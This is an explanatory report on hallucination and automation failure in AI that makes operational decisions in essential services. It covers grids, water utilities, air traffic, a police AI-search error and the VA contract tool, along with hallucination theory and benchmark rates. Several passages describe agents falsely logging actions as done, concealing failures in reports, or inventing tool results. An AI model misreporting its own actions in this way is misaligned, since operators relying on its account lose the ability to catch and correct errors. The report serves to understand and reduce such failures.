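# Hallucination and automation failure in AI systems that make operational decisions in essential services

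## Where AI makes operational decisions, and the terms used here

Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps to run power grids, water networks, air traffic, hospitals, banks, benefits offices and computing services. These are essential services, meaning that an interruption to any of them endangers life, safety, livelihood or public order. Keeping them running requires continual operational decisions. An operational decision is a choice that staff or software make while a service is running and that changes what the service does, such as opening a valve, rerouting a flight or stopping a payment.

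Machines have made many of these decisions for decades by following fixed rules, such as starting a pump when the level in a tank drops below a set point. Newer AI systems learn their behaviour from data and can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Some also write text, search records and send commands to other software. Newer systems can also produce false information that looks right, and like any other automation they can stop or do the wrong thing. Deliberate attacks on such systems are a separate subject.

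### One decision, from sensor to pump

In a simple example, a water tower supplies part of a town. A gauge in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, which passes it to a screen in the control room. One night the level starts to fall faster than usual.

Somebody has to work out whether the reading means that residents are using more water than normal, a main has burst, or the gauge is faulty. Pressure readings from nearby pipes and phone calls from residents who have seen water in the street help to tell these apart. The operator then chooses whether to start a second pump, close a valve to isolate the damaged pipe, send a crew to look, or wait for more readings. Finally, a command goes to the pump or the valve, and the next readings show whether it worked.

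Control-room work in other sectors has a similar structure. Vikas Singhvi of EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, divides a grid operator's job into sense-making, decision-making and action-taking, as Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026).

AI can be used at any of these points. A model can flag a gauge whose readings do not match those of nearby gauges, estimate how likely a burst is, summarise forty alarms in a paragraph, rank the options, or send the command. If AI only helps to interpret the readings, a person may still notice a mistake before any equipment moves, although that person is relying on the AI's account of the situation. When AI sends the command itself, an abnormal water level may be the first sign of a mistake.

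### Three kinds of AI in operations

Predictive machine-learning models have been used the longest in this work. They learn from past data to estimate a number or a category, such as tomorrow's water demand or the chance that a motor will fail within a month.

A current example is SMART, a planning system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended to the airspace of all 22 of its air traffic control centers on November 10, 2026. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes how AI analyzes airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints to predict traffic flows and possible conflicts. According to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), a team of specialists near Washington studies the data and sends recommendations to the FAA's command center, which relays them to air traffic controllers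 for consideration. The controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA says that in a first trial around Washington, 180 flights took a different route with the system's help, saving an average of 80 gallons of fuel and 10 minutes each.

Three days after the national launch, the FAA grounded flights across the country. Officials attributed the stop to communications issues and said they saw no sign of a link to SMART. Air Space Intelligence, the company that designed the system, also denied any link. These statements came within days, too early for a full investigation. Still, the grounding coming soon after the launch is only weak evidence that the AI caused it, because essential services also fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

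Large language models (LLMs) learn patterns from very large amounts of text and generate new text in reply to a request, so they can read a form, compare it with a procedure and write a comment on it. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's high-voltage grid, uses an LLM assistant to check outage requests. An outage here is a period when a line or a generator is out of service, often for planned maintenance. Staff must verify each request because an error can cause trouble in real time. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described the pilot version of the assistant, called Genie, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches relevant documents and the model then bases its answer on them. The assistant advises operators, who make the final decision.

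Genie has since gone live. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built Genie, says the system analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. The review as a whole takes about 40 hours of analyst time for each day of outages. The article gives figures for speed but none for how often Genie flags a sound request or misses a faulty one.

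An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through tools, not only through text. A tool here is any piece of software that the system can operate, such as a database search or a command that changes a setting. Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, runs one on its mobile network under the name RAN Guardian (RAN stands for radio access network, the antennas and equipment that connect phones). Geelen of Deutsche Telekom describes three steps:

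- One component searches public sources, including social media, for upcoming events, and estimates their size and location.
- Another assesses whether the nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, watches the network during the event, and recommends measures if the load gets high.
- A further component carries out the measures, for example by reallocating network resources or changing the configuration, and records what it did.

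*Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) reports that the agent triggered more than 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites that served about 130 large events. Only five sites reached peak load, and the agent adjusted those during the events. The company does not report how many actions were wrong or unnecessary.

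LeMagIT's *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026) found that AI agents in network operations still mostly advise staff, although autonomous systems are becoming more common as networks grow more complex.

Product names are a poor guide to which kind of system an operator has bought. OATI calls several parts of Genie "agents", but in outage review they write reports, answer questions and raise alerts, and a person decides. An OATI vice president told Latitude Media that California would be the first state to actively manage power outages with AI, which sounds like more authority than the assistant has. A better guide is what the software can change without a person. Many products mix all three kinds of system. For example, a forecast may feed a language model, whose recommendation an agent then carries out.

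### The Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. Engineers often use the Purdue model to describe where OT sits in an industrial organisation. The model dates from the 1990s and divides the organisation into levels, from the machinery at level 0 to the business offices at levels 4 and 5. The table follows the version that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, published with partner agencies in December 2025. The water utility column is illustrative.

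| Level | What it contains | In a water utility | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Tank gauge, valve, pump motor | Usually none; the devices supply data for predictive models |
| 1: Local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | The controller that starts and stops a pump | Small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies |
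| 2: Local supervisory | Systems and screens for watching and directing one process or line | The display for a pumping station | Predictive models that warn of early equipment faults |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Systems that cover a whole site, including stores of past readings | The database of pressures and flows | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Ordinary office and business computing | Work orders, planning, billing | LLMs and agents that analyse data and handle workflow |

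Predictive models are thus typical of levels 0 to 3, and language models of levels 4 and 5, partly because a controller often has to respond within a strict time limit. Engineers also want a pump controller, for example, to respond the same way to the same reading every time. LLM developers usually build some randomness into the output, which is harmless in uses such as drafting a report.

The division is becoming less strict, however. Emerson, a maker of industrial control systems, sells a language-model assistant for power and water plants called Ovation Virtual Advisor. *GenAI Comes to Infrastructure With Emerson's Ovation Advisor* describes it as the first generative AI assistant inside an automation system for these two sectors. Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* describes it as working directly in the control system environment,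 where it offers guidance and helps with troubleshooting. Such a model is much closer to the machinery than the table suggests, but its role is still advisory.

A level therefore indicates where software runs, not how much authority it has. An agent in the office network that wrongly closes a repair order can leave a pump broken for weeks without accessing a controller. The model is also limited outside industry. A bank or a benefits office has no valves and no level 0, so it is more useful there to count the steps and people between an AI output and its effect on a customer.

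### Hallucination and automation failure

A hallucination is a plausible but false output that an AI system presents as fact. Some authors prefer the word confabulation. Hallucinations include invented data, invented tool results, and reports that work is finished when it was never done. Their frequency varies greatly with the model and the task.

Alex Anderson of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gave an example from the power industry at the panel Khuhro describes. Grid engineers use a formal vocabulary in which every type of equipment or measurement belongs to a named class. Language models working with this vocabulary sometimes invent classes. The invented names look like real ones, so a reader who does not know the vocabulary well has little reason to doubt them.

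An automation failure happens when an automated system stops, acts wrongly, or works as designed in a situation its designers did not foresee. Suppose the controller at the water tower follows a rule to start a second pump whenever the level drops below 40%. A main bursts, the level drops, and the second pump starts, pushing more water through the break and into the street. The readings were all correct and the system generated no false statements, but the rule did not allow for a burst main.

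An agent can produce a hallucination and an automation failure in the same incident. For example, a utility's agent might respond to a burst pipe by sending a command to close its valve. The connection drops and the valve stays open, which is an automation failure. The agent then enters "valve closed" in the log, which is a hallucination. The false entry may well do more damage than the failed command, because an operator who knew the valve was open would send someone to close it by hand.

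In public debate, people often call any AI error a "hallucination." ABC News reported that members of the US Congress who asked for an audit of SMART were worried, among other things, that it might hallucinate safety-critical information. A wrong traffic forecast is better called a "prediction error," because forecasters expect some error and can measure it against what happened. There is no such expected margin of error for a made-up class name or log entry.

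### Human review, human supervision, fallback and safe state

People in the industry use "human in the loop" for several arrangements, two of which need separate names. Under human review, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. CAISO's outage process works this way, since Genie's analysis has no effect until a reviewer accepts it. Under human supervision, a person watches a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. When RAN Guardian changes a network setting on its own, the network staff can at most supervise. If the person is busy, a decision that needs review waits, while a supervised system goes ahead and the person has to notice any problem in time to act.

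A fallback is what keeps the service running, or stops it safely, when the AI is wrong or unavailable. For the water tower, the fallback could be the old fixed rule about tank levels, with an operator at a manual switch if the rule fails too.

A safe state is a condition of the service in which no harm follows if nobody takes further action for a stated time. The definition includes a time because the same stopped pump may be safe for six hours at night, when the tank is full and demand is low, but for only a few minutes at seven in the morning if the tank is nearly empty. Switching everything off does not always produce a safe state. A nationwide ground stop is safe for aircraft still at the gate, but aircraft already in the air need controllers to help them land, and the stop itself interrupts the service.

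### An example: the town water utility

The utility in this example and all its figures are invented. It supplies drinking water to a town, and its AI makes three kinds of decision, 2,000 a day in total. The AI starts, stops and adjusts pumps. It decides which alarms to show first and which to set aside. It also opens, schedules and closes work orders for the repair crews. Three human operators are on shift at any time.

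Two thousand decisions a day is one every 43 seconds. If the operators divided them equally and reviewed every one, each would have a little over two minutes per decision, working around the clock with no time for phone calls, crews or emergencies. Some mistakes also take longer to notice than others. A wrong pump command shows up in the pressure readings, often within minutes. But if the AI dismisses an alarm that mattered, or closes a work order for a repair that was never done, the operators may not find out until the equipment fails.

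Real utilities have begun to use AI for comparable tasks. The Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which operates 14 wastewater treatment plants, has piloted generative AI to optimise power consumption and chemical dosing, according to Xylem, a water technology company. The invented utility is probably further along in adopting AI than most real ones. Sela, Sowby and colleagues found in *Making waves* that research on water distribution still concentrates on specialised AI that detects patterns in data, and that generative AI is emerging as a way for staff to question complex systems in ordinary language.

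## Why models produce false outputs, and how often

Language models produce false statements partly because of how developers train them and partly because of how they test them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical account of both causes in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

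Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text until it assigns high probability to the kind of text that people write. During post-training, they adjust this base model to follow instructions and give useful answers, often by rewarding the outputs that a grader prefers. According to Kalai and colleagues, pretraining creates errors even when every sentence in the training text is true, and post-training often fails to remove them because of the way graders award points.

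### Generating valid text and recognising it

The argument about pretraining compares generating a valid statement with classifying a given statement as valid or false, which Kalai and colleagues call the "Is-It-Valid" problem. A base model can do both, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. Anyone can turn it into a classifier by accepting statements above a certain probability and rejecting the rest.

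Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this classifier on a mixture. Half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are false ones picked at random. They prove that the classifier's mistakes set a minimum for the model's own errors:

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. The classifier's threshold is a probability of 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures calibration at that threshold. It is the difference between the share of real text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

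The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and both lead to errors in generated text. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above the threshold and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects many true statements, a large share of real text lies below the threshold, and when δ is small, so does a similar share of the model's output. Valid statements below the threshold each have a low probability and are few compared with the false ones, so they make up only a little of that share, and the rest is false. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the mixture contributes only half of its error rate to the misclassification rate.

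For birthdays, the two subtracted terms are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.5%. Pretraining also tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. The main remaining term is the difficulty of telling true from false. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, whereas birthdays follow none.

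### Facts that appear once in training

When facts have no pattern, the minimum hallucination rate depends on the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. They expect a base model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts if 20% of those facts appear exactly once.

The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a survey belong to species that the observers saw only once, then roughly a fifth of the next birds they see will probably belong to species missing from the list. In the same way, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many similar facts are missing from it.

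The full bound subtracts a few corrections from the singleton rate. One of them, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, shrinks as the number of training examples N grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the minimum hallucination rate for a well-calibrated model is about 18%. With the same singleton rate and one million examples, the minimum is less than 8%, so the theorem is informative mainly for very large data sets.

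Much of what a utility's operators need to know follows no pattern, like a birthday. A valve's serial number or the date of its last service may appear only in a single work order that no model developer ever had. The theorem gives no error rate for a water utility, but it suggests that a model relying only on its training data is most likely to be wrong about local details.

Kalai and colleagues attribute other errors to a poor fit between the model and the task. For example, when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They say this is partly because language models process chunks of text instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training text, or fail on questions unlike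 anything in it.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. On a test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who use such scores to choose between models will favor the one that guesses.

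A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let p be the chance that an answer is right. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

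At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same model has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline. At t = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, so the model should always guess.

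Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question in established benchmarks, since developers focus most on those. They consider it impractical for a general benchmark to match penalties to real-world harm, because harm differs between applications. An operator with one application can do this more easily. If opening the wrong valve does 19 times as much damage as opening the right one does good, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. The rule is only useful if the system can estimate its own chance of being right, a separate problem with its own methods.

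### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Some researchers have concluded from results like these that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is true only of base models. They point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else. But such a system would be of little use for anything outside its list, and in other theoretical work they cite, researchers have found a general trade-off between avoiding invalid statements and covering the full range of valid ones.

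The lower bound also assumes good calibration, which post-training can make worse. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired outputs, and less well calibrated afterwards. For such a model, δ may be large, and the formula then gives little guarantee that the model must make errors. This is not evidence that the model makes fewer errors.

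A further objection concerns how the theory defines hallucination. An earlier version, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, did not distinguish true statements from false ones. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors directly, but assumes that the training text contains no errors.

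Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, take the opposite view, that a language model can generate unsupported text on any input and that making the model larger will not end this. They work for FlowX.AI, which has a commercial interest in the oversight system they describe. Still, the two positions are compatible in practice, because a model that is allowed to decline to answer can have a very low error rate and still get any particular answer wrong.

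### Current rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a quiz called AA-Omniscience on business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The models have to answer from memory, without documents or search tools. The company's hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

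The rate excludes correct answers and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer in the remaining cases.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest effort setting, which lets a model do the most computation before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

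The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first gives wrong answers to 236 of the remaining 400. At a rate of 4%, the second gives wrong answers to 16 and leaves the other 384 blank or partly answered. The two models have the same accuracy, but the first gives about 15 times as many wrong answers.

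Real models differ in accuracy as well. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, in which each wrong answer cancels out a correct one. Together with the other published figures, it allows a reader to work out approximate counts for several models:

| Model and effort setting | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
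| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on the test, although its hallucination rate is above 50%. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. With a 3-point penalty, Fable, Carbon and Argon would be almost level, at 42 to 44 points each. With a 9-point penalty, Argon would lead with about 30 points and Fable would fall to about −30. The models did not take the test with these larger penalties, and might have declined to answer more often if they had. Even so, the best model for a task depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

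A model's rate also depends on its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort. A low rate does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so earlier scores are not comparable with later ones.

Developers' own figures can be very different from those of outside evaluators. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day gave 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model. An operator who reads such a number in a sales document needs to know which questions the model answered and what the percentage is a share of.

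### Why a knowledge quiz does not predict operational errors

The quiz tests recall, but most operational decisions depend on information that arrives during the work. To decide whether a main has burst, a model needs current pressure readings, and it can misread them even if it recalls every fact about pipes correctly. A model that does badly on the quiz may still do well when it is given the right procedure.

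The questions are also harder than routine work, since Artificial Analysis drops the ones that most models can answer. And the quiz gives every wrong answer the same weight, although in a control room a wrong valve number in a command can do much more harm than a wrong date in a shift report.

Results on other tests support this caution. GPT-6 Astra, the model with a 50% hallucination rate on the quiz, ranked first in September 2026 on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, with a score of 69% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis also runs several tests that are closer to operations. In ITBench-AA, agents look for the cause of a failure in a computing service by going through recorded alerts and events. In EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, they carry out multi-step office procedures, and the grader checks the final state of the databases instead of the agent's account of it. These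 tests are better guides than a quiz, but a utility would still have to test a model on its own pumps, alarms and work orders.

### Errors particular to agents

An agent can be wrong about its tools as well as about the world. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe tool hallucination as misleading or incorrect information about tools that is plausible and hard to verify. They also mention agents whose reports conceal failures. At the invented water utility, these errors might look as follows:

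- The agent calls a command to isolate a water main, but the utility's software has no such command.
- It uses the real command for closing a valve and enters the number of the wrong valve.
- A pressure query returns 2.1 bar, and the agent writes 3.1 bar in its summary.
- The agent marks a repair as finished although the request to the repair crew never went through.

Software normally rejects a command that does not exist, so people usually notice this error unless the agent carries on as if the command had worked. A wrong valve number is more dangerous because the software accepts it. A false summary or completion report may stay hidden longest, because the people who could correct it are relying on the agent's account.

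Better reasoning does not necessarily reduce hallucination. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments on reasoning and tool hallucination, using a test they built for the purpose. They first used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that involved reasoning about tools, and tool hallucination increased as reasoning improved. To check whether the models had merely become too used to calling tools, they then trained models on pure mathematics, with no tools, and tool hallucination still increased.

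After reinforcement learning, they examined distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, and models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. They then ran controlled comparisons to separate possible causes. The increase was most closely associated with reasoning itself, and less closely with reinforcement learning in general or with a decline in following instructions.

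The second experiment is the most informative because it rules out the simplest explanation. The study dates from October 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then, so its findings may not hold for the agents a utility would buy today. Reasoning also prevents some errors, as in the letter-counting example. Operators should therefore test tool use again after any change of model or reasoning setting, even if the new version scores higher on other tests.

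### How errors accumulate over many steps

Agents often take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a small error rate per step can become a large one for the whole task. Suppose an agent has an independent 1% chance of error at each step. Its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one error. That chance passes 50% at 69 steps. To keep it below 5% over 50 steps, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

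This calculation treats every error as permanent, but agents can notice and correct some of them. If an agent sends a command to close a valve and then reads the flow meter, it may discover that the valve is still open and try again. If it corrects 80% of its errors, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of an uncorrected error over 50 steps falls to about 10%. The improvement depends on having an independent check, such as the meter. An agent that only rereads its own log, where it recorded the valve as closed, will not find the error. Repairs can also introduce new errors, and an agent cannot undo a command that has already drained a tank.

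The steps of a real task are not independent either. If an agent confuses two valves at step 3, every later step that involves the valve will also be wrong. Over 1,000 tasks of 50 steps each, again with an average error rate of 1% per step, an agent will make about 500 errors. If the errors are independent, they will be spread over about 395 tasks. At the other extreme, where each task is either entirely right or wrong at every step, they will all be in 10 tasks.

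Correlation between errors can therefore make failures rarer but much worse. A few hundred isolated errors give operators many chances to learn how the agent fails, whereas ten tasks that are wrong from beginning to end may look consistent because each step agrees with the one before.

Correlated errors also weaken self-correction. One common check is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, point out that this check fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer with high certainty. Using a second language model as the checker only partly solves the problem, because, as Răduță and colleagues warn, it can share the first model's blind spots, so that both accept a confident but wrong passage.

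### What retrieval cures

Retrieval-augmented generation, which CAISO's Genie uses, directly addresses the problem of rare facts. A valve's service date does not have to be in the training data if the software can fetch the work order. Pesaranghader and Li also recommend retrieval over retraining when a model's knowledge is out of date.

Retrieval leaves other errors in place. Răduță and colleagues cite a Stanford evaluation in which leading legal research tools made up citations and misstated court rulings, although their vendors had marketed them as free of hallucinations. Those tools used older models, so the result is weak evidence of how often current systems fail, but it does show that access to the right sources is not enough to prevent errors. A model can misread a good document or draw conclusions that go beyond it. The search can also return the wrong document, such as the manual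 for an earlier version of a pump, and the model may faithfully summarize the wrong instructions. If the search finds nothing, the incentive to guess remains, and Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers models with search and retrieval.

The greatest benefit of retrieval may be that it makes answers easier to check. When a model takes a number from a document, ordinary software can look for that number in the document without using a language model. Răduță and colleagues describe such checks, including whether the number stands next to the expected label and whether the items on an invoice add up to the stated total. A water utility could compare every valve number in a proposed command with the work order it came from. This would catch an invented number, but not a wrong number in the work order itself.

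Using a language model to judge each answer extends checking to free text, but the judge will miss some errors. If 1% of the invented utility's 2,000 daily decisions rested on an unsupported statement, a judge that catches 95% of such cases would miss, on average, one of the 20 each day. Retrieval does little to prevent an agent from falsely reporting its own actions, such as logging that it closed a valve when the valve never closed.

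## How an error becomes a disrupted service or a harmful decision

A false output causes harm only when a person or machine acts on it, for example when an operator relies on the agent's false "valve closed" entry. To explain a disruption, an investigator has to trace the error from the system that produced it to the person or machine that relied on it, and find where a check could have stopped it.

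Errors reach the public by at least four routes. A person can rely on false content when making a decision. A model can misread a large number of records. An automated decision can take effect without review. Several automated components can interact in ways their designers did not foresee.

### False content enters a human decision

On November 6, 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel with no visiting supporters in the ground. On October 16, the city council's safety advisory group, which is made up of local bodies, had advised the club to give the visitors no tickets. West Midlands Police, the local force, had recommended the ban.

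The police had first planned to admit the visiting fans. They changed their position after a video call with Dutch commanders, who had dealt with disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer who took handwritten notes later disposed of them.

AI output then entered the file in stages. On October 9, the chair of the advisory group asked the police for a clearer rationale. A commander replied the next day with several questionable claims about Amsterdam. Some of them came from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry. After the ban drew heavy criticism, the group agreed to reconsider the matter on October 24, and the police wrote a longer report for that meeting. In it, they wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against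 West Ham United on November 9, 2023.

The two clubs never played that match. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, investigated the case for *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). An interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the claim was "an AI hallucination" from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

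The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the group made its decision eight days before it received the report. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, has nonetheless described the report as underpinning the ban. The inaccurate letter of October 10 came before the decision. Officers left its errors out of their oral briefing on October 16, although Cooke thinks the commanders would have had them in mind. AI output may therefore have influenced the ban, and the paper the group used to reconsider the ban certainly contained some.

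People made many of the other mistakes. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. The police wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, which the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told inspectors the figure was 1,200. The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police reported that someone had thrown a Maccabi supporter into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, had affected the force's assessment.

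The force's dedicated intelligence structure normally validates such material and could have caught the false match. But officers bypassed it for some of the report, and the commander responsible for match intelligence took no part in the writing. The advisory group might have caught other errors, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record, but the Home Affairs Committee found that the group did not challenge the police enough.

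No one marked which sentences came from AI. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not know about it at first. Guildford told Parliament in December that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search. He corrected his account on January 12, 2026, eleven weeks after the report.

Two days later the home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026), and he retired that month. In August 2026, the IOPC announced it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according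 to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

### A model misreads records at scale

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care and other services to millions of veterans. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, looked for VA contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote a program that had a language model label a contract "munchable" if it judged that the VA could do without it.

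The tool used cheap, outdated models that got basic facts wrong. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

The tool also misjudged what the VA needed. Lavingia told the model to mark anything that was not "directly supporting patient care", and it marked a contract for internet service, which the department plainly needs. ProPublica attributed this to unclear and conflicting instructions, and noted that neither Lavingia nor the model had the knowledge to make such decisions. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* includes parts of the prompt, which told the model to spare systems for electronic medical records but left it to work out which other services support patients directly.

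The false contract values were hallucinations. Listing the internet contract was an automation failure, because the model followed a rule that did not fit the case. Checking every figure against its source would have corrected the values but left the internet contract on the list.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs later counted 655 cancelled contracts, and that the VA's own lists were incomplete and contained errors. The count of 655 is at most an upper limit on the tool's effect, because officials may have cancelled some contracts for other reasons. The link is clearer in individual cases, such as a contract for maintaining a gene sequencer, which the tool flagged and the VA later cancelled, according to ProPublica. The GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, says that such devices help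 in developing cancer treatments.

Lawmakers argued that nobody had reviewed the contracts individually, as CDO Magazine (2025) reported. Such a review would have been feasible. At 20 minutes each, 2,000 contracts would take about 670 hours, or less than two weeks for ten people. Ordinary software could have caught the wrong values sooner. A thousand contracts with exactly the same price are suspicious, and a few lines of code can count repeated values or compare contract values with payment records.

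### Decisions take effect with no reviewer

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better customer service and more accurate data among the new system's goals. The agency also had MiDAS use logic trees, fixed sequences of rules that lead from one answer to the next, to decide whether people had committed fraud.

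In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how a case moved through the system. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later ruling, and Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) add details:

1. MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies and flagged them.
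2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. If the claimant did not return it, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud.
4. After a 30-day appeal period, it began to take money from the person's wages and tax refunds.

The agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 went through all of these steps without human review. The rules also treated a missing reply as evidence of guilt, although people fail to answer letters for many reasons, and some may not have understood what was at stake. The court found in its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that the forms did not adequately tell claimants that the agency suspected them of fraud. State auditors also said in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17 (2016).

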